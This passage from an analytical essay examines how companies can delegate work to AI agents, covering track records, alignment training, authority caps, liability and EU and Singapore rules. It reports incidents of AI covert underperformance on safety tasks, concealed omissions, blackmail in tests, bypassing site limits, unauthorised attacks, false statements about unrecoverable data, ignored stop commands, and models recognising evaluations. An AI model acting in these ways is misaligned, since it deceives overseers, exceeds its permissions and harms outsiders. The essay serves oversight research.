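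The paper is a proposal and reports no experiments. It also identifies gaps in existing protocols. Under A2A, which lets agents exchange tasks, an agent accepts a task as finished once another agent marks it complete, and the format has no standard place for a chain of signatures. AP2, a payment protocol, supports signed spending limits and keeps an audit trail, but can't check the quality of the work.

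A fair test would run the same tasks through chains of two, five and ten agents, with and without signed reports, shrinking permissions and firebreaks. Researchers would plant errors at known links and include some sub-agents that submit false reports. They would then count how many errors reached the final result and how often an investigator identified the right link, and record how much extra time and computing the safeguards used.

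### Tracing one wrong payment

Suppose the company's rule is to pay only for the quantity delivered. A supplier bills the company for 100 boxes at $50 each, but only 60 arrive. The company should pay $3,000 but pays $5,000. Three agents handled the bill. A coordinator gave the job to a matcher, which compared the documents and passed the payment to a payer.

| Record | Content | Consistent with the record above? |
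|---|---|---|
| The company's rule | Pay for the quantity delivered | |
| Coordinator's task for the matcher | Confirm that the goods arrived, then have the bill paid | No, the quantity is missing |
| Matcher's task for the payer | The goods arrived, so pay the bill | Yes |
| Payer's order to the bank | $5,000 | Yes |

The bank statement points to the payer, but the payer did what the matcher asked. The matcher also did its job as described, since goods had arrived. The coordinator changed the instruction by shortening it, which can be seen only by comparing the first two records.

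If the coordinator had passed on the full rule, the fault would lie further down, and the company would need to know whether the matcher misread the delivery record or never opened it. To cover these cases, it needs to keep:

1. its own rule as it stood that day;
2. every handover, both as the sender wrote it and as the receiver got it, because a long message may not fit in the receiver's context window;
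3. the documents each agent opened, in the version it saw;
4. each agent's model version, standing instructions and permissions;
5. one reference number that connects all of these to the payment.

The software that runs the agents should write these records, since agents sometimes leave things out of their own reports. *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mateescu, 2026) argues that users must be able to work out what an agent did, on whose authority and for what purpose, and that oversight fails once a chain becomes too complex to follow. A complete log, like the one Passi and Singh describe, may technically meet this standard but take half an hour to read. A clerk can compare the four lines in the table in under a minute.

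Under Google DeepMind's framework, the coordinator answers to the company for the whole payment, whichever agent made the mistake. The company still needs to find the faulty link to fix it. Here it should make the coordinator attach the original rule to every task. With that rule, the matcher could have noticed the discrepancy between 60 boxes and 100. The company can also search the handovers for every other bill the coordinator passed on with the same shortened instruction, and check those payments first.

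## Judging an agent by its values and track record

After the company traces a wrong payment to its coordinator agent, it has to decide how much freedom to give that agent. It can judge the agent by its apparent aims and its record so far, and relax the checks if both look good.

### The ally principle

Political scientists who study how legislatures hand power to government agencies have a rule called the ally principle. Other things being equal, the closer an agent's aims are to the principal's, the more freedom the principal should give it. Wouter Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) explains the trade-off behind the rule. A principal who knows less than her agent can let the agent decide, or ask for advice and decide herself. Asking keeps her in control, but an agent with different aims has a reason to slant the advice.

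Suppose the company's buyer knows how many boxes to order and her manager doesn't. As far as the manager can tell, any number from 0 to 100 is equally likely to be best. The buyer always wants 10 more than the best number, because she gets the complaints when stock runs out. Large mistakes do disproportionate damage, so let the loss be the square of the error.

1. If the manager decides alone, she orders 50, and her average loss is 100² / 12 = 833.
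2. If the buyer decides, she orders 10 too many every time, and the loss is 10² = 100.
3. If the manager asks for a figure and believes it, the buyer adds 10. If the manager subtracts 10, the buyer adds 20. Exact figures are therefore worthless, and the most the buyer can credibly report is whether the best number is above or below 30. The manager then orders 65 or 15. (At exactly 30 the buyer wants 40, which is equally far from both, so she has no reason to lie.) The average loss is 308.

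| Extra boxes the buyer wants | Buyer decides | Manager asks, then decides | Manager decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 159 | 833 |
| 10 | 100 | 308 | 833 |
| 20 | 400 | 608 | 833 |
| 30 | 900 | 833 | 833 |

Here, delegating is better for the company until the buyer wants about 29 extra boxes. Dessein similarly concludes that, in general, a principal should delegate unless the gap between her aims and the agent's is large compared with her own ignorance.

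She does have to be competent. A different buyer who shares the company's aims perfectly, but whose estimates have a standard deviation of 15 boxes, would lose the company 225 on average, while the biased expert loses it only 100.

The calculation also assumes that the manager knows how far a buyer's aims differ from the company's, and she usually doesn't. Suppose nine buyers in ten want exactly what the company wants, and the tenth takes favours from a supplier and orders 40 boxes too many. The average gap is 4 boxes, and if every buyer had that gap, the average loss would be 16. The actual average loss is 160, all of it from the tenth buyer. The company therefore needs a way to tell what an agent's aims are, and the obvious evidence is its past conduct.

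### What a clean record proves

Suppose the clerks open 1,000 of an agent's invoices and find nothing wrong. If the agent's true failure rate is *f*, the chance of such a record is (1 − f)¹⁰⁰⁰. At a failure rate of 0.3%, that is about 5%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because after *n* tasks without a failure

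upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 / n

A hundred tasks without a failure put the upper limit on the failure rate at 3%, and 10,000 put it at 0.03%. A single failure in 1,000 tasks raises the limit from 0.3% to about 0.47%. The true rate may be far below the limit, or zero. But after 1,000 tasks without a failure, a company that processes 1,000 invoices a day can't rule out nearly three bad payments a day. Here the record is used to predict how often the agent will fail, so it can be useful even if the agent doesn't care about its reputation.

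The rule holds only if the clerks would have noticed every failure. If they notice 70% of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to 0.43%, and if they notice 13.6%, it rises to 2.2%. The record must also cover the work as the agent submitted it, because later corrections would hide the agent's errors.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how easily a search can miss a failure. The company had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models got into real outside systems without authorisation. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. The scan had overlooked a set of transcripts, and a fourth incident, from January, was not discovered until August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million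 transcripts, using an initial filter that flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding all four again is some evidence that the wider search worked, but four is a small number to test it on.

### When the past is a poor guide

A clean record is weakest as evidence about rare, large losses. Suppose an agent has a 1-in-10,000 chance on each task of making a mistake that loses $5 million. The expected loss is $500 a task, more than most invoice errors cost, yet the agent has about a 90% chance of completing 1,000 tasks without making the mistake. The company would need 30,000 clean tasks to bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to 1 in 10,000. Few principals can wait that long, and even that limit may be too high if the loss would ruin the company.

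A track record also predicts conduct only on tasks that resemble past ones. An agent that has handled only domestic bills has shown little about how it handles foreign ones. Similarly, good conduct reveals little about an agent's aims unless the agent faced temptations that a bad agent would probably have given in to. Suppose the company thinks that one agent in ten is an exploiter of the sort Han and colleagues modelled, which behaves well until the checks relax. After an agent completes 1,000 clean tasks under full checking, the probability that it is an exploiter is still one in ten, because an honest agent and an exploiter would have the same record. If exploiters instead cheated on 1% of checked tasks, the same record would make that probability negligible.

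Judging an agent by its record in tests is harder in practice when the model recognises tests. According to Transformer, a newsletter on AI, GPT-6 Astra mentioned much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator that tested Astra before release, concluded that this limited what Apollo's tests could show.

After an update, the company has to decide how much of the old version's record to carry over to the new one. A short trial of the new version can rule out a large deterioration but is nearly useless for detecting a small one. Suppose the company gives an update a 20% chance of having introduced a fault that spoils 2% of invoices, and otherwise expects almost no failures. After 100 clean checks of the new version, the chance that the fault is there falls to about 3%, and after 200 to about 0.4%. The old record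 therefore saves a lot of checking, since the company doesn't have to begin again with 1,000 files. But if the fault would spoil only 0.2% of invoices, the chance that it is there is still about 14% after 200 clean checks.

Developers also rely on the track records of earlier versions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that experience with the company's earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment (aims or conduct that depart from what the developer intended) unlikely in the new ones. Public use strengthens a record because many people can then notice faults. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed in February that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model.

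### Training an agent's character

Employers who can't wait for a long record look at how a candidate was brought up, trained or educated. The developer of an AI agent controls its training, and so can try to give it good values directly. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far that this can work.

Kutasov and colleagues started from a known failure. In 2025 Anthropic had put models from several developers into fictional companies where, for example, an AI agent learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down. In one version Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 of 100 runs, according to Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026). Kutasov and colleagues think this happened mainly because nearly all of Claude's safety training had been ordinary conversation without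 tools, so in an unfamiliar setting the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including from science fiction about bad AIs. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

The researchers then trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and measured how often each copy chose the unethical option in three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

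| Training material | Size, in tokens | Average misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None added | | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same situations, with the AI also explaining its ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a person facing a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

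The second row is surprising because every example showed an AI declining to do almost exactly what the tests would tempt it to do, yet these examples made little difference. Examples that included reasons worked much better. The advice conversations did equally well with a small fraction of the material, even though the person faced the dilemma in them and the AI took no action. The quality of the answers also mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why), misconduct rose to 19%.

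In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The gains from such training also lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores.

We'd expect transfer from advice to action if the model had learned something like a value. By contrast, training on situations close to the tests lowered misconduct on those tests but not on broader audits that the researchers had kept separate. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on test-like situations, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. A company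 choosing a model should therefore ask its supplier for results on tests unlike the situations the model was trained on.

The good results also call for caution, partly because they come from Anthropic's tests of its own models, mostly older ones. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewards cheating. They also found that a model gave different answers when asked about "Claude's" beliefs than when asked about its own.

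Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, was much less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a summary of experience rather than an experiment, but it is broader than one set of tests. It is also compatible with the account of Kutasov and colleagues, who tried many variants of training to find some that carried over, and had others that did not. Recent scenarios also support this less optimistic view. Exame reports that in one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro made unauthorised changes to a research project in 19 of 20 runs and concealed 11 of them. The people who ran it had picked scenarios likely to expose faults, so little can be inferred from these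 numbers about everyday use.

Good training gives the invoice company reason to expect better conduct from a new agent before it has any record. The company still needs the checks when the agent moves to a new kind of work, because that is where trained character most often fails to carry over.

### An agent with scruples

Good character might also make an agent less of an ally. GPT-6 Astra's lower score on coding work labelled as safety research, about 10% against 16%, may be an example. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI linked the gap to ethical doubts. The figures that IT之家 gives from that report show how strong the link was:

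| Runs left out of the comparison | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 6 points |
| Open refusals | 5 points |
| Also runs whose reasoning showed a decision to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also runs whose reasoning expressed any ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

A model that holds back on a task is an example of what economists call hidden action. A researcher who sees a poor result can't tell whether the idea was bad or the model held back. One OpenAI project on detecting sabotage by models made no progress for days until the staff switched to another model. According to the passages that thezvi quotes, the written reasoning in most such sessions contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour.

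When employees used Astra day to day, its reasoning showed that it had decided to silently withhold help in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. These are minimum figures, because they count only decisions that the model wrote down. Even if every case were visible, someone who read 1,000 safety requests would have about an 8% chance of finding none.

Neither an older record nor the usual tests would have given much warning. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap, but Astra's grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning. OpenAI had meanwhile found Astra less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings can be true, since an agent can obey prohibitions more reliably and still be worse at admitting that it hasn't done the work. An instruction to be careful widened the gap by half.

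People disagreed about how bad this was. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought the model was uncomfortable with tasks such as training other models to break their safeguards, and that its motive didn't seem malicious. The AI researcher Neel Nanda replied that an aligned model would have told the user it didn't want to help. Both could be right, but Nanda's point matters more to a principal, for whom candour about disagreement is probably worth more than agreement on every question of ethics. If an invoice agent openly refuses to pay a supplier it thinks is dishonest, the company can look into the supplier, explain itself or give the bill to a clerk. It can do none of these if the agent quietly loses the bill. In one of OpenAI's cases, Astra left part of the requested data out of an export and decided not to mention this in its summary.

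### Stated values and conduct

Asking an agent about its values would be easier, but an incident in July 2026 suggests that the answers can be misleading. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was running a cybersecurity test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

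*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Yet when the institute asked it separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful, so it could evidently recognise the wrong and still commit it. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, models that knew the constitution better also blackmailed less, so knowing the right values has some connection with conduct but doesn't guarantee good conduct.

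Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but wrote more often that they were being tested. Their better conduct may therefore reflect better values or a guess that they were being watched.

Explicit limits may work better than an appeal to the agent's values. In a different, fully simulated test by the same institute, GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on an outside party in 29.2% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that the rate fell substantially when the instructions stated that anything not listed was out of scope. Adding that statement takes almost no effort, though the result isn't fairly comparable with the Claude replays because the models and tests differed.

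### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's assessment covered Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased model that its staff were using. Anthropic argued that the models probably couldn't do much harm unnoticed, and that the misalignment it knew about would do little damage. It also argued that severe misalignment it didn't know about was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably stop much of the remaining harm.

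The argument therefore drew on capability, character, track record and monitoring together. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of the alignment training and the safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

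The review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review of it.

It makes sense to rely most on an agent's limited ability. If an agent can't do serious damage without being noticed, the principal doesn't need to know its aims, and the problems with clean records and test-taking matter much less. But the company has to be right about what the agent can do, and a model might hide an ability as well as an aim. Anthropic listed this among the limitations of its argument, along with the possibility that abilities change suddenly as models grow.

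An argument that an agent is safe because its abilities are limited also stops holding once models become capable enough. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied partly on the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4, and models have improved a great deal since. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

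The invoice company's assumptions can expire in the same way, on a smaller scale. It may have relaxed its checks partly because its agents couldn't have produced a convincing false delivery record. Each time the supplier releases a more capable model, the company has to test that assumption again, even if the agents' track record is still spotless.

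## Limited authority and liability

A principal who isn't sure of an agent's aims or abilities can limit what the agent is able to do. If an agent that handles invoices can pay out only a small amount, the company doesn't need to know whether the agent would misuse a larger one. But limits also block some good work, and they prevent only the harms that somebody thought to limit.

### Delegation sets

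Holmström's *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984) studies a principal who can't pay the agent according to results. The principal can only set a range of permitted actions, now known as a delegation set, and the agent chooses freely within it.

The company's buyer always wants 10 boxes more than the best number, which is between 0 and 100. When she decides freely, she causes an average loss of 100. Suppose the company caps her orders at 90.

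1. When the best number is 80 or less, she orders 10 too many as before, and the loss is 100.
2. When the best number is above 80, she wants more than 90 and has to stop there. Her order is then wrong by at most 10 in either direction, and the average loss is 10² / 3 = 33.
3. The average over all cases is 80% × 100 + 20% × 33 = 87.

The best cap in this example is 90, because 90 is the right order on average in the cases where the cap stops her. If she wanted a different number of extra boxes, the best cap would be 100 minus that number.

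| Extra boxes the buyer wants | Best cap | Loss with the cap | Loss without a cap | Manager decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 87 | 100 | 833 |
| 20 | 80 | 293 | 400 | 833 |
| 30 | 70 | 540 | 900 | 833 |
| 40 | 60 | 747 | 1,600 | 833 |

A cap lets the company use what the buyer knows, even if the buyer wants 30 or 40 extra boxes. The manager only has to make sure that no order exceeds the cap, which software can do, without finding out the best number or studying the buyer's reasons. She does need to know whether the buyer tends to order too much or too little, since a cap would not help with a buyer who orders too little.

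### A cap per payment and a daily total

The invoice company already has a person approve every payment above $50,000. This limits the loss on a single payment but not the total loss in a day. An agent that a dishonest supplier has won over could make 1,000 payments of just under $50,000 each, for a total of nearly $50 million. A supplier who knows the limit can also split a false bill for $80,000 into two for $40,000 each.

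Suppose the payments that agents make on their own usually come to $1 million a day, and the company has its payment system stop them at $1.3 million. Now

largest loss = daily total × days until someone notices

With a daily limit of $1.3 million, the company can lose $6.5 million if nobody notices for five days. It can reduce this further with a separate daily limit on payments to recently added suppliers. If that limit were $20,000, a bogus new supplier could take at most $100,000 in five days. Each limit has to cover all the agents together, because if ten agents each had their own limit of $1.3 million, the company could lose $13 million a day.

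A low limit on total daily payments also delays honest ones. If the daily total follows a bell curve with a mean of $1 million and a standard deviation of $150,000, a limit of $1.3 million would stop some payments about one day in 44, and a limit of $1.15 million about one day in six. Someone then has to decide whether to release the stopped payments, and a person who releases them every week may soon stop checking them closely.

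Limits also make deterrence more practical. With checks on 5% of files, the company needed a sanction of $400,000 to deter a clerk from taking a $20,000 bribe for approving a false bill. If the clerk can approve bills of only up to $2,000 on their own, no supplier will offer more than $2,000 to get a false bill approved, so a sanction of $40,000 is enough.

A small budget limits the damage a poor agent can do, as an experiment with a vending machine shows. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had Claude stock the machine and set its prices. At the offices of the Wall Street Journal, the agent lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. People could easily talk it into bad deals, but its losses were limited because it ran only a small shop.

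Unlike money, which is easy to add up, other kinds of harm may accumulate without anyone keeping count. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes an investor who was building a product with Replit's AI coding agent. He had written his main restrictions in capital letters. On the ninth day the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and made up 4,000 user records. Huang argues that each step looked plausible by itself, and that people approve individual steps without approving their combined effect.

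A limit of 20 deleted records a day would have kept the loss small if the database had enforced it. The investor's instructions were in capital letters, but the agent could still ignore them.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) uses the term "bounded autonomy" for designs that let agents make payments within a mandate. Its definition of a financial agent depends on the power to start a transaction, so a simple script with access to a wallet may count, while a highly autonomous chatbot that can't commit anyone's money doesn't. By the same reasoning, the company should base an agent's limits on what it can access as well as how capable it is.

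### Undoing a mistake in time

A reversible action is harmless only if someone notices it in time. Suppose a company can recall a wrong payment for five days, and each day there is a 10% chance that someone spots it. The chance that nobody spots it in time is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

| Chance of noticing each day | Still lost with 2 days to recall | With 5 days | With 10 days | With 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
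| 5% | 90% | 77% | 60% | 21% |
| 10% | 81% | 59% | 35% | 4% |
| 20% | 64% | 33% | 11% | 0.1% |

The company can therefore check payments sooner or allow more time to check them. For example, it could match payments to delivery records every night, or hold each new supplier's first payment for ten days. Neither requires anyone to watch the agents while they work.

An agent can make a reversible mistake permanent by wrongly reporting that it can't be undone. The Replit agent told the investor that he couldn't recover the deleted data, although he could. If he had believed the agent and stopped trying, the data would have stayed lost.

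A stop command may also fail. Huang describes a researcher at Meta who gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email. When it began deleting messages in bulk, she told it to stop several times from her phone, but it continued until she shut down the program. A stop button should therefore cut off the agent's access instead of sending it another instruction. Gardhouse and colleagues add that automatic shutdowns work only for events that someone foresaw, and that rolling a system back requires a safe earlier state. A company can restore a deleted file from a copy, but it can't undo the effect of an email that a customer has already read.

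### Harm to outsiders

The costs and benefits so far have fallen on the company, which chose how closely to watch its agents. But on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website run by the Philadelphia police. This harmed the interests of people who had no say in how closely the model was watched.

Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The model submitted a false tip about the murder, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October. The website had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached the homicide investigators.

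Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases as having had minimal real-world impact. That seems right, but the spam marking, rather than Anthropic's supervision, prevented the harm here. During those 72 days, a detective could have questioned an innocent person because of the tip, and withdrawing it in October would not have undone that. The police called the delay unacceptable. In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), they pointed out that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families.

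The limits on the model also had a gap. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out sending forms. Unlike a list of prohibited actions, which allows everything else, a delegation set lists what the agent may do. For example, Anthropic could have let the model read any page but submit forms only on test sites.

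Even a complete list might not have been enough. Anthropic classes most of the behaviour it reported as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't finish a task. In some cases Claude used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own web tool, and in others it reached data that a website had put behind a fee or an access token. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This limit is much easier to enforce than a list of forbidden acts, but tests without the live web may reveal less about how a model behaves on it.

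Outsiders can't protect themselves from an agent they don't know about. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that US officials now require AI companies to notify those affected by such incidents. Notification gives victims a chance to undo the harm, but only after the company has noticed the incident.

### Making someone pay

A company that ignores harm to outsiders will check its agents too little. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, gives the company a reason to count that harm and moves the decision about monitoring to whoever has to pay.

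Suppose the invoice agents also report suspected fraud to a register that other companies consult. Twice a month they wrongly report an honest supplier, who loses $10,000 in business each time. A clerk could review the reports before they go out, which would cost $3,000 a month and catch 70% of the false ones, saving the suppliers $14,000. The company has no financial reason to pay for this review unless it is liable for the suppliers' losses. If it is liable for the full loss, the review saves it more than four times what it costs. With liability in place, regulators don't have to work out the right amount of checking, and the company is free to find a cheaper method.

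**Unclear causes.** A supplier may never learn that it lost customers because of a false report. If only one false report in ten leads to compensation, the review saves the company $1,400 a month, less than its $3,000 cost. The company will pay for the review only if victims recover more than about 21% of their losses. Even a victim who finds out about the false report may not know whom to blame, since one company may have trained the model, another built the agent and a third given it the task. Lawyers call this the problem of many hands.

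**Insolvent operators.** A company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a small operator with $1 million in assets runs an agent that has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $500 million of damage. The expected harm is $500,000 a year, but the operator expects to pay only $1,000 of that, so it has no financial reason to spend $50,000 a year on a safeguard that would remove the risk. Economists call such an operator judgment-proof. A larger company can put itself in the same position by running its riskiest agents through a subsidiary that owns very little.

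**Very large harm.** Some losses would exceed the assets of any company, and others, such as deaths, can't be repaired with money. A bond covers losses only up to its amount. For these risks, the law has to limit in advance what agents may do, because damages claimed afterwards come too late.

Compulsory insurance could correct part of this. If the small operator had to insure against the full $500 million, the premium would be at least $500,000 a year, and the safeguard would be cheap by comparison. The insurer would then have a reason to monitor, and could require daily totals and good records. But insurance weakens the operator's reason to take care, so insurers usually make the customer bear part of each loss.

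Agents that share a model are harder to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the failures are independent, it pays about ten claims a year and rarely more than 20. If all the companies rent the same model and a single fault affects them all, the insurer may pay nothing for decades and then owe $1 billion at once. It could learn little about this risk from past claims, especially if the supplier keeps changing the model.

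### Kolt on agency law

Courts have long applied agency law to people who act on behalf of others. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2026) uses it as a guide to AI agents but doesn't claim that it applies to them directly.

Under agency law, an agent has to interpret its authority. It must stay within its instructions, make reasonable inferences about what the principal wants, and sometimes ask for clarification. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves open which site to use, what to sell and how to market it. No principal could list every exception in advance, so the law adds a general duty of loyalty to cover the gaps. Kolt would like a similar duty for AI agents but acknowledges that building it into them is much the same problem as aligning them.

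Kolt then argues that three standard remedies work poorly on AI agents.

- **Incentives.** An AI agent doesn't care about money by default. Developers could make one that does, but they would then create the very conflict of interest that agency law exists to control. Besides, many failures come from a lack of competence, which a bonus can't fix.
- **Monitoring.** Apart from the agents' speed and scale, it is odd to rely on people to check systems built to outperform them, and AI checkers have similar weaknesses to the agents they check. Monitoring also only finds problems, so somebody still has to act on them.
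- **Enforcement.** Fines, prison and disgrace may mean nothing to an AI agent. Shutting one down may be expensive if a business depends on it, and a capable agent might resist.

The argument about incentives is right about money but too broad about rewards in general, since several models in Malenfant's experiments closely followed a stated payoff. GPT-6 Astra withheld effort, which shows that competence is no longer the only problem. The argument about enforcement is stronger, and Kolt therefore looks to the people and companies behind the agents.

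Kolt proposes three principles for new rules. Inclusivity means that agents should consider people other than their users, such as the families in the Philadelphia case. Kolt does not settle whose interests should count or how to weigh them. Visibility means identifying agents, logging and tracking what they do, and giving outside auditors more access to the underlying models. Liability means making the companies that develop and run agents pay for harm.

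Under agency law, a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much control the principal has. Kolt warns that if courts applied this rule unchanged to AI, an operator could reduce its liability by supervising less. Kolt would instead assign liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it.

Agency law also makes principals liable for negligence in choosing, training or supervising an agent. Under a comparable rule for AI, the invoice company could be liable for dropping its spot checks. But negligence covers only foreseeable harm, and a company could argue that nobody would have expected a web-browsing test to produce a murder tip. Kolt doubts this limit suits agents whose behaviour is hard to predict.

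Holding specialised agents to a higher standard could backfire too. Large developers might avoid making them and leave the work to companies with less money for safety.

### Oversight duties in the European Union and Singapore

Liability lets a company decide how to supervise its agents. The European Union's AI Act instead requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. These include safety components of certain products, and systems for sensitive uses such as employment and access to education. An agent that screened job applicants would count as high-risk, though one that pays suppliers probably would not.

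Article 14 requires the provider, meaning the company that supplies the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As appropriate to the risk, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems;
- interpret its output correctly;
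- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

The deployer (the company that uses the system) must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the system and suspend its use if certain risks appear. These duties don't apply yet, because a 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products.

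Gardhouse and colleagues find that these duties fit agents poorly. In their reading, providers must specify oversight measures, but deployers have no clear duty to put them in place, even though they are closest to the work. The Act also assumes that a person can follow what the system is doing and that stopping it leaves things in a safe state.

Kolt's own article is mainly about what new rules should achieve, while this joint one examines an existing law and finds that it regulates the wrong thing. The Act classifies systems largely by their intended use, but an agent's risk depends heavily on its tools and permissions, which can change after the sale. An invoice agent, for example, is fairly harmless when it can only read bills and much more dangerous once it can pay them. Makers of the tools that agents use also often fall outside the Act's main categories.

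Enforcement is another weakness. In late 2025, the EU's AI Office had about 125 staff for all its work on AI. Gardhouse and colleagues want regulators to continuously monitor how agents behave in use, and they admit that this takes expertise and money as well as better rules.

Singapore's non-binding Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI gives more weight to limits that a company can set for itself. In Huang's summary, it calls for assessing risks in advance, limiting an agent's permissions, keeping people accountable, and using technical controls, tests and continuous monitoring. Limiting permissions reduces the problems a human supervisor has to catch, whereas Article 14 concentrates on helping the supervisor catch them.

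Huang criticises both for not explaining how to detect a series of permitted steps that leads to a result nobody authorised. A daily limit on total payments does this for spending, and a company can set similar limits on deleted records or messages sent. A limit is harder to set for false statements, because even one false tip to the police can be too many. For such actions, the company has to require approval each time or withhold permission.
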